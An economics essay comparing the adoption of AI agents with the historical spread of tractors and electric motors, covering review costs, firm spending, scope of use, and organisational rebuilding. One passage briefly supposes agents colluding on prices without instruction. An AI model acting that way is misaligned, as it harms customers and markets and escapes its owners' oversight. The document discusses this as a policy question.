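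Wages affect the adoption of agents much as they affected the adoption of tractors. The condition can also be written as *a* < *w*(*ph* − *v*), where *ph* − *v* is the hours the agent saves after review and redoing. On task A that is 0.9 hours, so the agent saves money at any wage above $5.56. On task B it is zero, so the agent doesn't save money at any wage. Rising wages speed up the adoption of agents only for tasks on which agents already save time, and falling wages, like falling horse prices, would make the old method more competitive.

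OpenAI's benchmark paper *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) gives real values for these quantities. Professionals compared AI models' work with that of other professionals on 220 tasks from 44 occupations. The average task took an expert 404 minutes and cost $361 in wages, while reviewing a model's attempt took 109 minutes and cost $86. GPT-5's attempts cost about 76 cents each, 474 times less than the experts' work, but experts preferred them to the human work only 39 percent of the time. After paying for review, and for an expert to redo the tasks where its work wasn't preferred, using GPT-5 was 1.18 times cheaper than not using it.

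These figures imply that a model has to produce usable work at least 24 percent of the time to cover the cost of reviewing its work. An older model, GPT-4o, cost about 7 cents per task but won only 12.5 percent of the comparisons, so using it cost more than doing without it, while the model that cost eleven times as much per task saved money.

The models in GDPval are now more than a year old, and newer ones would do better. The test also treats any output worse than the expert's as useless, although reviewers described most of GPT-5's losing outputs as acceptable. But the savings from better models are limited as long as someone reviews everything. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates that with 109 minutes of review, even a perfect GPT-5 would make the work only 3.6 times faster. The cost would fall by a factor of about four at most.

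Greater reliability also reduces the amount of review worth doing. In Lijo's model, a reviewer who spends more time is more likely to find an error, but with diminishing returns. Suppose that it takes five minutes on average to find an error, ten to fix it, and ten hours to deal with one that the reviewer misses. To minimise total time, the reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on each output if one in ten is wrong, and less than one minute if one in a hundred is. Below an error rate of 0.85 percent, checking isn't worth the time. But a firm cannot know that an agent is this reliable without checking its work first, and Lijo calculates that the firm would need 352 outputs in a row without an error to be 95 percent confident.

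The break-even condition leaves out the errors that reviewers miss. At a wage of $50, an error that takes ten hours to fix costs $500, so missing one in 8 percent of runs on task A would cancel the $40 gain. Having another AI model do the review reduces *wv*, but that model may check too little if it underestimates how often the drafter makes errors. In Lijo's experiment, an AI reviewer checked financial briefs drafted by another model. When Lijo told it the drafter's true error rate, it let no wrong figures through. When told a rate ten times too low, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of briefs.

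### What firms spent in 2026

Many firms have found agents more expensive than they expected. *Over half of businesses admit they're facing significantly higher AI costs* (Cawley, 2026) reports that bills have risen although the price of tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, has fallen. A survey by the software review site G2 found that 46 percent of companies running agents in regular operation had unexpected cost overruns. *企業導入 AI Agent 陷成本泥淖 近半數預算失控超支* (葉, 2026) lists the main causes as unbudgeted integration work, too little technical support after launch, and a lack of detailed monitoring, none of which is the price of the model. The break-even condition omits integration costs because the firm pays them once, before the first run.

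The price of runs does matter once employees use agents heavily. Uber spent its entire 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months, after ranking teams on an internal leaderboard by how much they used them. Its president, Andrew Macdonald, said it was hard to connect the extra use to more useful features for customers, Fortune (2026) reported. Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026) reports that the company then limited each employee to $1,500 a month per coding tool. At $50 an hour, an employee who reaches that limit has to save 30 hours a month to cover the tool's cost. Willison (2026) points out that Uber must have set the budget in 2025, before anyone could have predicted how popular coding agents would become. The overrun is therefore partly the result of a bad forecast, and it doesn't prove that the agents were a waste of money.

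Some firms spend far more. Landymore (2026), in *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*, cites data from the payments company Ramp that put the heaviest users at around $7,500 per employee per month. A full-time worker at $50 an hour earns about $8,000 a month, so agents at that price have to nearly double the employee's output to be worth the money. Landymore (2026), in *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents*, presents as a sign of the same problem a remark by Bryan Catanzaro, an Nvidia vice president, that his team spends far more on computing than on staff. But his team does deep-learning research, which needs a lot of computing with or without agents.

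A farmer knew the price of a tractor before buying it, but a firm learns the price of an agent's run only afterwards. An agent that gets stuck may keep calling the model and adding to the bill until someone stops it. *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) describes a survey in which 21 percent of enterprises could not stop such spending in real time. For those firms *a* is an average that a few very expensive runs can push up, so they may not have a figure like the $5 in the table.

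### Does renting remove the reason to wait?

AI models are improving much faster than tractors did, so most firms would have a good reason to wait if they had to buy them outright. But firms rent them, so when a provider releases a better model, a customer can often switch the same day, and the provider bears the loss on the old one.

In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026) works out when faster progress should still make a firm wait. In this model, a firm that installs an AI system now gets a share *ρ* of any later improvement in AI without paying for installation again. Suppose a system costs $150,000 to install and would save $100,000 this year, and next year's models would raise the saving to $250,000. Over the two years, a firm that installs it now and cannot upgrade gains $50,000 after the cost of installation. A firm that waits a year gains $100,000, and one that installs it now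 and gets the whole improvement gains $200,000. In this example, installing now is better whenever *ρ* is above one third.

*ρ* was close to zero for a tractor, and Manuelli and Seshadri assume a tractor's features never change after it leaves the factory. It is close to one for a rented chatbot. An agent that a firm has connected to its own databases and procedures falls in between, because a new model may need new instructions, tests and permissions. Firms appear to be trying to keep *ρ* high. The median enterprise in Plumb's report uses three platforms for coordinating agents at once, partly to avoid depending on a single supplier.

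Tewari also considers a third option, a small trial that teaches the firm something without committing it. The more uncertain the future of AI is, the more a trial is worth, because the firm can drop it if things go badly. This fits the Census finding that most firms that had let AI take over tasks had handed over only a few. The finding would fit equally well if agents were unprofitable on most tasks, and Tewari's paper is a theory with no data of its own to tell the two explanations apart. Tewari does cite Gandhi and colleagues, who found that firms whose workers were more exposed to generative AI cut investment after a popular AI assistant launched in late 2022, and who interpret this as waiting.

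Some executives think waiting is the bigger risk. Cohen (2026), who runs a company called AI Economics and has an interest in the answer, argues in *Our AI agent experience* that a company can recover from overspending on AI in the next quarter but cannot recover from being left behind. The first claim holds for rented agents, since a firm can cancel a subscription, though it can't get back what it spent on integration. The tractor gives less support to the second claim, because a farmer who waited until the late 1940s paid about the 1920s price for a much better machine.

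## From a few uses to many

Later tractors were better partly because they could do more kinds of work. Manuelli and Seshadri's index measures each tractor's quality as a single number, so it doesn't show that the same machine could be very useful on a wheat farm and nearly useless on a corn farm. Gross (2017), in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*, argues that a technology spreads in both scale and scope. Scale is the share of potential users who have adopted it. Scope is the range of uses it suits, which determines who the potential users are.

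### The tractor and the cornfield

The Fordson could not weed corn or cotton because it sat too low to pass over the growing plants without crushing them. A 1922 study cited by Gross estimated that an ordinary tractor could do 77 percent of field operations in grain but only 38 percent in row crops.

The saving on a corn farm was even smaller than the 38 percent suggests. According to the same study, a corn farm needed five or six horses to do all its work, and it still needed four to six for the work a tractor could not do. A farmer who bought a tractor could therefore sell two horses at most. In 1922 only about 6 percent of farms in six Corn Belt states had a tractor.

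International Harvester, a large maker of farm machinery, had begun work on a tractor for all crops by 1919. One of its engineers recalled that nobody knew much then about how to build one. The company built many costly prototypes, according to an earlier draft, Gross (2016). In 1921 its executives voted to stop funding the project, which survived only because the company's president had set money aside for it. The resulting tractor, the Farmall, went on general sale in 1925. It stood high enough to clear growing plants, and farmers could adjust the distance between its wheels to fit the rows. It was outselling the Fordson by 1927 or 1928. John Deere brought out a rival in 1928, and Allis-Chalmers did so in 1930.

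Gross used serial numbers to count the tractors made by the four main manufacturers, which together built about 80 percent of American tractors. Fixed-tread models, which could not work among row crops, made up 96 percent of these firms' output from 1917 to 1928. The change to general-purpose models took time even after the Farmall was on sale. They made up only 9 percent of output in 1925–28, a third in 1929–32 and over 85 percent in 1933–40.

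### Wheat counties first, corn counties later

If the tractor's limits held back corn farmers, tractors should have spread first where farmers grew wheat and later where they grew corn. Gross tested this with farm census data on 1,033 counties in twelve Midwestern states. He estimated how the rise in tractor ownership varied with the shares of a county's farmland in wheat and corn in 1925, before the Farmall could have influenced what farmers planted.

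| Each extra 10 points of farmland in | Extra rise in farms with tractors, 1925–30 | 1930–40 | 1925–40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 4.4 points | 0.4 points | 4.2 points |
| Corn | 0.2 points | 4.1 points | 4.4 points |

The two small figures are statistically indistinguishable from zero. By 1940 corn counties had made up the whole difference.

Many other things changed on Midwestern farms in these years, so Gross added controls for earlier mechanization, other crops, farm size, horses and labour costs, mortgage debt and interest rates, climate, distance from manufacturers' branches, and New Deal relief. With all the controls that apply to each period, wheat's lead over corn in 1925–30 falls from 4.2 points to 3.0, and corn's lead over wheat in 1930–40 rises from 3.8 to 4.9. In the states quickest to plant hybrid corn, corn's lead is smaller but still clear, at 2.7 points. The mechanical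 corn harvester cannot explain the change either, because only about 10 percent of Iowa farms had one in 1940, when 55 percent had a tractor.

The strongest evidence comes from the 1940 census, which recorded the age of each farm's newest tractor. In corn counties, that tractor was much more likely than in wheat counties to have been made after 1935, and much less likely to have been made before 1930.

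The evidence for the 1920s is weaker. Iowa and Illinois, the main corn states, kept level with North Dakota and Kansas, the main wheat states, from 1920 to 1925, although the Fordson was just as unsuited to corn then. The wheat states pulled ahead only after 1925, so something else must have changed there. Farmland in the Dakotas, Nebraska and Kansas grew by 7 to 12 percent between 1925 and 1930, and the need for power to work the new land probably explains part of their lead.

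Gross also estimates the effect of an earlier general-purpose tractor. If tractors had spread as fast with corn as with wheat, about 32 percent of Midwestern farms would have had one in 1930 instead of 26 percent, an increase of 25.7 percent. By 1940 there would have been little difference. The extra tractors would have saved 111 million hours of work in 1930, equal to about a tenth of the region's hired farm labour. This estimate of the hours saved is probably too high, because it assumes that a 1930 tractor saved as much labour as one from the mid-1940s.

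### Why manufacturers start with narrow uses

Gross's model has one manufacturer, two groups of users (wheat farms and corn farms) and a set of implements for each group. The share of group *a* that buys a tractor is

*D*ₐ = *F*((*z*_g + *z*ₐ) × *T*ₐ)

where *z*_g is the tractor's quality in all uses, *z*ₐ is its extra quality for group *a*, and *T*ₐ is the quality of that group's implements. *F* rises from 0 towards 1, with diminishing returns. General quality costs more to develop than quality for one group. Wheat farmers already have implements that work with a tractor, while corn farmers start with none, so their *T* is zero.

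Suppose there are 100 farms of each kind, *F*(*x*) is 1 − e^−*x*, and wheat implements have a quality of 1. Raising the tractor's quality for wheat by one unit sells 63 tractors. Raising its quality for corn sells none, because that quality is multiplied by zero. A unit of general quality would also sell 63, all to wheat farmers, but at a higher cost. The manufacturer therefore develops the wheat tractor first.

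After that, adding a unit of general quality lets the manufacturer sell another 23 tractors to wheat farmers. If the improvement also prompts another firm to make corn implements of quality 1, then 63 corn farmers will buy tractors too. But the manufacturer ignores those 63 sales because, in the model, rivals have copied its improvement by the time the corn farmers buy. It also earns nothing from the implements that others sell. It therefore counts only 23 of the 86 sales when deciding whether to pay for the improvement.

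A manufacturer that also made implements would capture more of the gain. This fits the history, since International Harvester made implements and developed the Farmall, while Ford left implements to others and had no such project. But two companies are a weak test. International Harvester's executives voted against the Farmall because of its cost and slow progress, and a company that expected to keep all of the gain might have done the same. The assumption that corn farmers had no implements is also too strong, because they had plows that a tractor could pull. Gross shows that the same order can arise if the first group is merely larger, cheaper to serve or better supplied with implements.

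### Agents started with software

Language models reversed this order, because they were general from the start. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) classified 8.7 million messages from 973 organisations that pay for ChatGPT. The most common uses were writing, communication and summarising information, but people also often used ChatGPT for legal and regulatory work, finance and data analysis.

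Agents built on the same kind of model have a much narrower range of uses. OpenAI first designed its agent, Codex, for software. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) describes software output as valuable and comparatively easy to check. In June 2026 the average engineer at a customer organisation generated 26.8 percent of their AI output in Codex rather than ChatGPT, compared with 1.9 percent for the average legal user.

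*How are AI agents used?* brings together several studies that sort AI use by occupation. The table shows the percentage of each product's use that falls in three fields.

| Field | ChatGPT | Claude chatbot | Claude programming interface | Comet, a browser agent | Downloads of public agent tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 37 | 36 | 52 | 30 | 92 |
| Office and administration | 8 | 8 | 15 | 5 | 1 |
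| Science | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

Computing's share is highest in the last column partly because the people who download such tools are mostly developers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a lower figure. Software engineering accounted for almost half of a sample of nearly a million actions that agents took through the company's programming interface. No other field, including finance and customer service, accounted for more than a few percent. Even this probably overstates software's share of the jobs given to agents, because a coding job can involve hundreds of small actions.

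Agents look much more widespread when researchers count organisations. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that in the McKinsey survey 12 percent of respondents said their organisations were scaling agents in IT, 11 percent in knowledge management, 10 percent in software engineering and 3 percent in manufacturing. These figures depend heavily on the question. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, report from the same survey that about 20 percent were scaling coding agents. *How are AI agents used?* cites another survey in which 44 percent of 69 practitioners had agents working in finance and banking, almost as many as in technology, and 17 percent in legal compliance. As with farms and horsepower, both ways of counting can be right, because many organisations have an agent somewhere outside software, but agents do most of their work in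 software.

AI in general is spreading across business functions in a different order from agents. The Census supplement asked about fifteen functions, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57 percent of the firms using AI used it in three or fewer. The most common were sales and marketing (52 percent), strategy and business development (45 percent) and IT (41 percent). Distribution, production and sourcing were the least common. The 57 percent may make use look narrower than it is, because a small firm may not have fifteen separate functions. Still, marketing ranks above IT, which suggests that AI in general spreads first to work where a person wants a draft, while agents spread first to work where a computer can test the result.

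### What now plays the part of the row crop

People who use a chatbot make up for what it lacks by pasting in documents, judging the answer and acting on it. An agent that does the whole task needs access to the firm's systems, a way to check the result, and permission to act. These are the implements in Gross's model. Where they are missing, a better AI model does little to increase adoption.

**Access** is the most like a tractor implement. Agents act through tools, and 84 percent of the servers studied in *How are AI agents used?* offer tools for only one field of work, just as a corn harvester can't harvest wheat. Tools that let an agent operate any web browser or computer are most like a Farmall. They and other general-purpose tools made up 14 percent of published tools but 45 percent of downloads. Comet works in the browser, where its users can already reach many of their accounts,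 and the mix of fields it is used for looks more like a chatbot's than a coding agent's. This supports the comparison, but Comet's users include people doing personal errands, so the similarity may have more to do with who uses it than with access.

A shortage of tools can't be the whole explanation, though, because developers have already made many tools that few people download. Office and administrative tools are 2.9 percent of published tools and science tools are 3.5 percent, but each group accounts for only 1.1 percent of downloads. Some of this gap is measurement error, because the figures leave out connectors built into chatbots, which office workers are more likely to use.

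Checking an agent's work is easier in software, where a programmer can run the code and its tests, than in law, where a lawyer has to read the contract. Since review can cost a firm far more than the agent's run, an agent equally good at both jobs will pay off sooner in software. No general-purpose tool solves this problem, although standard forms and automatic checks could reduce it for routine work such as matching invoices to payments.

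**Permission** is a separate obstacle, because a law or professional rule may require a person to do the task or sign it off. A labour-market study by Anthropic compared the tasks that an earlier rating said a language model could speed up with the tasks for which people used Claude. The rating included authorising drug refills, but the study found no sign of Claude doing this. It suggests legal constraints, software requirements and human checking as possible reasons for such gaps. Legal constraints can hardly explain most of them, because the gap is also large in computing and mathematics, where few tasks need a licence. There, the rating covered 94 percent of tasks and Claude's use only 33 percent, though people may do some of the remaining tasks with other companies' models.

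When one step can't be automated, automating the others can also be less worthwhile. Gross cites the economist Warren Whatley's account of the cotton South, where no machine could pick cotton well until the 1940s. Landowners hired workers by the year to be sure of having them for the harvest, so a tractor that did the spring plowing saved little labour cost. In Texas and Oklahoma, where farms could hire migrant pickers for the harvest alone, tractors spread in the 1930s. An office that must keep a pharmacist or an accountant to approve the final result is in a similar position. But a person can fill the hours an agent saves with other work more easily than a corn farmer could find work for idle horses.

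In the Census data for North Carolina, the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* found that businesses with no plans to adopt AI most often called it "not applicable". Like the corn farmer, some may have work that the technology does not suit. Others may be wrong, because the second most common reason was not knowing what AI can do.

The tractor's history suggests that when adoption takes off in a field and how fast it then spreads can have different causes. In the 1940s tractors spread fastest in counties that grew little wheat or corn, though no new kind of tractor had come out for them. Gross thinks wartime labour shortages were the more likely cause. The rapid adoption of agents by programmers is therefore weak evidence of when agents will take off in law or administration. A delay in those fields need not be permanent, since tractor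 adoption in Iowa and Illinois had come within two percentage points of that in North Dakota and Kansas by 1940, fifteen years after the Farmall went on sale.

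## Rebuilding the workplace around the machine

The electric motor did not have the Fordson's problem, because it could turn nearly any machine that a steam engine could. Yet factories got most of the benefit only in the 1920s, after their owners changed the buildings, the machines and the order of the work. Economists call such changes complementary investment, meaning spending on the buildings, equipment, procedures and skills needed to get the full benefit of a new machine.

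### From one engine to a motor on each machine

A steam-driven factory lost much of its power on the way to the machines. Devine found estimates in engineering journals that turning the shafts alone took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. Operators filled the oilers every day and shortened belts that had stretched. Belts also ran between floors through holes that let fires spread, unless the owner paid to enclose the belts in a tower.

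The first factories to use motors on a large scale kept all of this and replaced only the steam engine with a motor, which turned the same shafts. In 1895 one motor in the basement of a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, drove 1,200 looms, using power from a dam upriver. Changing only the engine took little work and let a mill use cheap water power from a distance. Otherwise, small plants usually saved money by switching to electricity, because small steam engines burned a lot of coal for the work they did, while large plants with efficient engines usually did not save. Most owners had given up the arrangement by the end of the First World War, but a shoe factory in Maine ran on it until 1962.

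Under group drive, each motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines. General Electric's plant at Schenectady, New York, was probably the first to do this on a large scale, with 43 motors for about 40 shops. The plant could switch off a shop that had no work, or run one department overtime without turning every shaft in the building. A breakdown stopped only one group of machines.

Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent, but fuel was only 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of making a product, so the saving was at most about 0.75 percent of that cost. Devine thinks the indirect gains mattered at least as much. A factory could put machines that did related work in the same shop. Owners could also build factories in new shapes. The Keating Wheel Company's 1897 plant, for example, had six wings at right angles to the main building. Many owners paid lower fire insurance premiums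 because they no longer needed holes in the floors and walls.

Unit drive gave each machine its own motor and removed the shafts altogether. It needed far more motor capacity, because each motor had to cope with its own machine's peak load. For example, ten lathes that each need 5 horsepower at full load, but together rarely need more than 10, could share one 10-horsepower motor under group drive. Under unit drive they would need 50 horsepower in total. In practice, total capacity was often five to seven times as high as under group drive. Owners saved on shafts, oiling and belts, and could build lighter roofs, but equipping a plant for unit drive still usually cost somewhat more. With running costs included, unit drive was probably slightly cheaper.

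Driving the machines was probably about a twentieth of the total cost of production, so even a large saving on power would have made little difference. The main gain came from higher output. F. B. Crocker, a Columbia University professor who summarised manufacturers' reports in 1901, found that output often rose by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and workers. Owners could place machines in the order of the work, so materials travelled a shorter distance. Without belts overhead, cranes could reach any part of the shop, and lamps cast fewer shadows. The Government Printing Office fitted forty more presses into the same building.

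Crocker's figures came from firms that had converted early, which probably had the most to gain. They also mix the effect of motors with that of whatever else those firms changed at the time.

David and Wright describe the single-storey plant that unit drive eventually made possible. Its machines stood in a line so that materials moved through without doubling back, and its walls could be lighter because they no longer had to support shafting. Ford's Highland Park factory, where the company developed its moving assembly line, used both group and unit drive, so the new layout did not require every machine to have its own motor.

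### Why owners kept the old shafts

A few manufacturers had adopted unit drive before 1900, but it became the usual form of electric drive only after the First World War. Nobody counted how many factories used each system, so Devine infers the date from what engineers wrote, how toolmakers designed their machines and when utilities could supply enough power. As late as 1926 an engineer at General Electric still recommended group drive for many purposes.

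Some of the delay was beyond factory owners' control. In 1901 toolmakers rarely built machines that could connect directly to a motor, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30 percent of their products. Cheap electricity also came late. In 1909 factories generated their own power for 64 percent of their motor capacity. By 1919 they bought power for 57 percent of it from utilities, whose prices had fallen substantially in real terms since the middle of the decade.

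But David and Wright think the pace was slow before the 1920s largely because the old factories still worked and were unprofitable to replace. In an invented example, an old steam-powered plant costs $100,000 a year to run. A new electric one would make the same goods for $85,000 a year, but interest and wear on the new building and machines would add $30,000, for a total of $115,000. The owner should keep the old plant, because the money spent on it is gone either way. Another owner who faces the same prices but needs a new plant anyway should choose electricity, because a new steam-powered plant would cost $125,000 a year, including interest and wear.

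Electrification thus depended on how fast old plants wore out and how many new ones firms needed, just as the tractor's spread depended partly on how long horses lived. The 1920s were a good time for investment, and firms that built new plants could design them for unit drive from the start. Owners' delay in replacing old plants is another reason to doubt that Crocker's gains were typical, since few would have had good reason to wait if most factories could have produced 20 to 30 percent more with the same workers and machines.

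### The surge of the 1920s

For about three decades before 1919, total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year. David and Wright calculate that it then grew by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. Over that decade it rose by 76 percent, compared with about 22 percent in the private economy as a whole.

In the indexes that Devine reproduces, output per hour of work rose by 47 percent between 1889 and 1919, but output per unit of capital fell by 37 percent, because factories increased their buildings and machines much faster than their output. In the 1920s both measures rose, output per hour by 72 percent and output per unit of capital by 52 percent, as one would expect from better layouts.

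Productivity growth also sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, so a few spectacular inventions cannot explain the acceleration. David and Wright find that output per unit of capital rose more in industries that had electrified more, and that this link strengthened during the decade.

David and Wright add a second cause, the price of labour. In the decade before 1914, more than a million Europeans a year had immigrated to the United States. The war stopped this, and laws passed in the early 1920s kept the numbers low. Industrial wages, relative to prices in general, were 50 to 70 percent higher after 1920 than ten years earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and workers changed jobs less often. David and Wright argue that this suited the new factories, because a plant in which materials flowed continuously was easier to disrupt and so benefited more from reliable, long-serving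 workers. Higher wages also gave owners more reason to save on the labour of carrying materials around.

Britain offers a rough test of this argument. Wages also jumped there between 1913 and 1924, and factories electrified quickly once the country had a national grid. Total factor productivity growth in manufacturing rose too, but only from 0.6 percent a year before 1914 to 1.9 percent between 1924 and 1937. So higher wages and electric motors were not enough to produce a surge as large as America's. David and Wright point to American managers' long experience of high wages and to the growing supply of high-school graduates, who could learn new routines quickly. But Britain also lost export markets and had an overvalued currency in the 1920s, so the comparison cannot show how much each difference mattered.

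Firms in this period also found new ways to save capital besides electrification. In the early 1920s Ford cut the time it took to turn ore in the mine into a finished car from 14 days to 3.4, according to Devine, who credits the company's control over its own mines, ships and railways. Damron (2025) notes in *Gains from Factory Electrification* that estimates of electrification's share of the decade's productivity growth range from a quarter to a half. These estimates rest on national or industry totals because the original census forms for individual factories no longer exist.

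### What electricity did for North Carolina's cotton mills

Damron found a substitute for those forms in North Carolina, where a state department published yearly details of individual factories. The reports let researchers follow 714 cotton mills between 1905 and 1926. Over that period, the share of mills using electricity rose from 5 percent to 83 percent, while the share using steam fell from 82 percent to 17 percent.

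The mills reported the value of their output only from 1912, so the productivity results cover 1912 to 1926. Damron compared each mill's productivity before and after it adopted electricity with the change over the same years in mills that did not. Labour productivity rose by about 10 percent and total factor productivity by about 9 percent. Comparing each mill with itself removes the effect of lasting advantages, such as a good location, but it cannot rule out changes that came at the same time as the motors, such as a new manager who also made other improvements.

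Electrified mills used more horsepower and more spindles per worker, but this explains little of the gain. They did not run more night shifts or make noticeably more valuable cloth. Damron concludes by elimination that they must have rearranged their machines to move cotton through the mill more efficiently. The reports do not describe the layout of any mill.

Mills that ran entirely on electricity produced about 11 percent more per worker than mills without it, while those that combined it with steam or water produced only about 1 percent more. The gap fits the argument that old shafts limited what a motor could do. But the comparison is between different mills, and the all-electric ones may have been better run or newer. Damron calls the evidence suggestive.

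Mills that used only water power were slower to electrify than mills that used only steam. Damron attributes this partly to the money owners had already sunk in water power, and partly to its low running cost. The second explanation seems stronger, because owners had sunk money in steam engines too, but had to keep buying coal to run them.

The new mills are better evidence that old buildings and machinery slowed adoption. After 1915 most new mills used electricity from the start. Only 19 of the 136 that entered the industry after 1919 did not, and three of those had taken over an existing factory. In 1929, 77 percent of the power in North Carolina's cotton mills was purchased electricity, compared with 41 percent in Massachusetts, where the industry was older. Damron also finds that access to capital and distance from a power plant affected which mills electrified.

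The gains Damron found are far too small to explain the national surge. Motors' share of factory horsepower rose by 25 percentage points between 1919 and 1929. If the factories that switched had each gained 9 percent, manufacturing productivity would have risen by about 2 percent over the decade. It actually rose by 76 percent. Cotton mills may have had less to gain than other factories, and many may have converted cheaply at first. Even so, most of the surge must have come from reorganising factories that already had motors, or from causes largely unrelated to electricity.

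### Investment that the statistics miss

Reorganising a workplace can lower measured productivity at first, before it rises above its starting point. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve. It arises because statisticians count a new lathe as investment, but when employees spend months redesigning the workflow, statisticians count their hours as an input and usually record no output from them.

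Suppose a firm has 100 workers who make 100 units of goods a year. For one year, 20 of them rebuild the firm's procedures instead of making goods. Afterwards, all 100 work in production and make 110 units a year.

| Year | Workers making goods | Workers rebuilding | Goods made | Measured productivity | With the rebuilding counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
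| During | 80 | 20 | 80 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| After | 100 | 0 | 110 | 1.10 | 1.06 |

During the rebuilding, measured productivity falls by 20 percent because the official figures leave out what the 20 workers produce. If their work is worth the 20 worker-years it took, productivity has not fallen. Afterwards, the official figures overstate the gain. The new procedures are a kind of capital, and if interest and wear on them come to 20 percent a year, that is equivalent to 4 worker-years annually. The firm is then using the equivalent of 104 workers to make 110 units, a gain of 6 percent, but the official figures leave out the extra 4 and show 10 percent.

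The J-curve does not fully explain the slow decades before 1919. Between 1889 and 1919, measured capital rose more than fivefold, while output rose only about 3.3-fold. Factory owners were making large investments that had not yet paid off, on top of any hours they spent reorganising.

For AI, the J-curve makes weak productivity figures hard to interpret. When nine in ten executives report that AI has had no effect on their firm's productivity, their firms may be in the dip, or AI may not be helping them much. A firm could tell the difference sooner if it recorded the hours its staff spent on integration and checked whether later work cost less.

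### What a firm has to rebuild for agents

Offices have arrangements that suit work done by people, just as factories once had layouts that suited shafts. Bryan (2025), in *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, calls these arrangements architecture, which includes communication habits, senior managers' skills, understandings with suppliers, licensing rules and laws. A worker can try a chatbot without changing any of them, much as the mill in Taftville could install a motor without moving a loom. Bryan, an economist at the University of Toronto, argues that the most valuable uses of agents require such changes, so the benefits will lag behind agents' technical ability, perhaps by many years.

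Bryan lists five obstacles, from the easiest to the hardest:

1. explaining to the agent what the firm wants done
2. making sure that the agent actually tries to do it
3. getting the intended result once other people and other agents react to what the agent does
4. getting the agent the information and help it needs from people or other AI systems
5. getting partners, suppliers, customers and regulators to let the agent act.

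Bryan considers the first two technical problems and assumes, for the sake of argument, that engineers will solve them. This is a large assumption, because a firm has to keep paying for review until it can rely on agents to do what they are asked.

Companies may also need to change how they review work. Johnston and colleagues cite research by Demirer and co-authors on coding tools, which found that large gains on individual tasks led to smaller gains in finished products, because people later in the process remained a bottleneck. A company whose agents write code twice as fast gains little if the same few engineers must approve each change. Other work by Demirer's group finds that AI raises productivity most when it can carry out several consecutive steps. Factories arranged machines in the order of the work for a similar reason.

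Connecting software can give an agent some of the data it needs, but some of what it needs is not in any database. Bryan imagines a car manufacturer that uses an agent to buy a component. The agent has to know what the rest of the company is planning, and some of the people who know have reasons not to say. A worker might hide how much time a new part would save, for fear that managers will expect more output. The agent's choice may also affect people's careers, so they will try to influence it. Factory owners did not have this problem with motors, though they may well have had it with the workers who ran the machines.

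A firm's internal rules often reflect an older way of working. Many companies' software approval process assumes they buy software in large packages from outside vendors. If an agent can cheaply write a small program for a single project, approval may take longer than the project. Rules about how managers may monitor and discipline staff raise a similar problem once an agent can measure performance continuously.

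Contracts and liability are harder because a firm cannot change them alone. An agent could negotiate a 20,000-page contract that covers more possibilities than any person could follow. Bryan asks who would sign it, and whether a person should be liable for terms they could not read and understand. The other party also needs a way to know that the agent represents the firm. Bryan thinks the law will have to tie each agent to an owner and deal with agents that collude on prices without being told to.

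Factory owners also depended on outsiders for tools designed for motors and for cheap electricity. Some of these suppliers helped because they stood to gain. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend manufacturers motors and to do the engineering and installation for free. AI companies have the same incentive to pay for some of their customers' rebuilding, but they can't make any changes in the law that it requires.

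Bryan's ranking is a judgment without data behind it, though the spread of agents so far fits it. Agents have spread furthest in software, where they can often work within a company's own files without needing anyone else's consent. But software is also the field where their work is easiest to check, so its lead does not show which obstacle matters most.

### What the gap at OpenAI shows

OpenAI's staff face fewer of these obstacles than almost anyone. Johnston and colleagues compared how OpenAI staff used Codex in June 2026 with how outside organisations and individuals did. The first row of the table gives Codex's share of each group's combined output tokens from Codex and ChatGPT.

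| Percentage | OpenAI staff | Other organisations | Individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex's share of output tokens | 99.8 | 63.3 | 16.5 |
| Active users who used Codex | nearly all | 17.3 | under 1 |
| Codex users who used a skill that week | 96.2 | 30.4 | 25.7 |
| Codex users who ran two or more agents at once that week | 89.3 | 32.6 | 36.1 |

The last two rows, on skill files and parallel agents, roughly measure how far people had reorganised their work around agents. Most users outside OpenAI had not done so. In organisations, about one user in six accounted for the 63.3 percent, so the typical employee was still using a chatbot.

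All three groups had access to Codex, and Johnston and colleagues argue that the groups would have used it in similar ways if only the model's ability mattered. The gap in usage is good evidence that other factors matter, possibly including access to files and systems, managers' expectations, staff skills and review procedures. OpenAI also set no limits on its staff's usage and ran training sessions.

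The change inside the company was fast once it reached departments other than engineering. In January 2026 engineers already did more than half of their AI use in Codex, measured by output tokens, while legal and recruiting staff hardly used it. Codex's share of AI use in such departments reached about 20 percent by early April and about 75 percent a month later. Johnston and colleagues suggest that agents may spread faster than electricity did, because firms can try out a new workflow without rebuilding a plant. That is plausible for work that employees can rearrange themselves. OpenAI's experience is weaker evidence on Bryan's fifth obstacle, since its lawyers can draft documents with Codex without any court or customer changing its rules.

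The study cannot show how much of the gap other firms would close by rebuilding, because the users differ in too many ways. OpenAI's employees know the models unusually well, many of them write software, and they work for a company that wants its product to succeed. Johnston and colleagues say that OpenAI is not a typical organisation. Some outside firms may also use a competitor's agents, which the figures leave out. OpenAI wrote the study, sells Codex, and paid two of the university co-authors as contractors.

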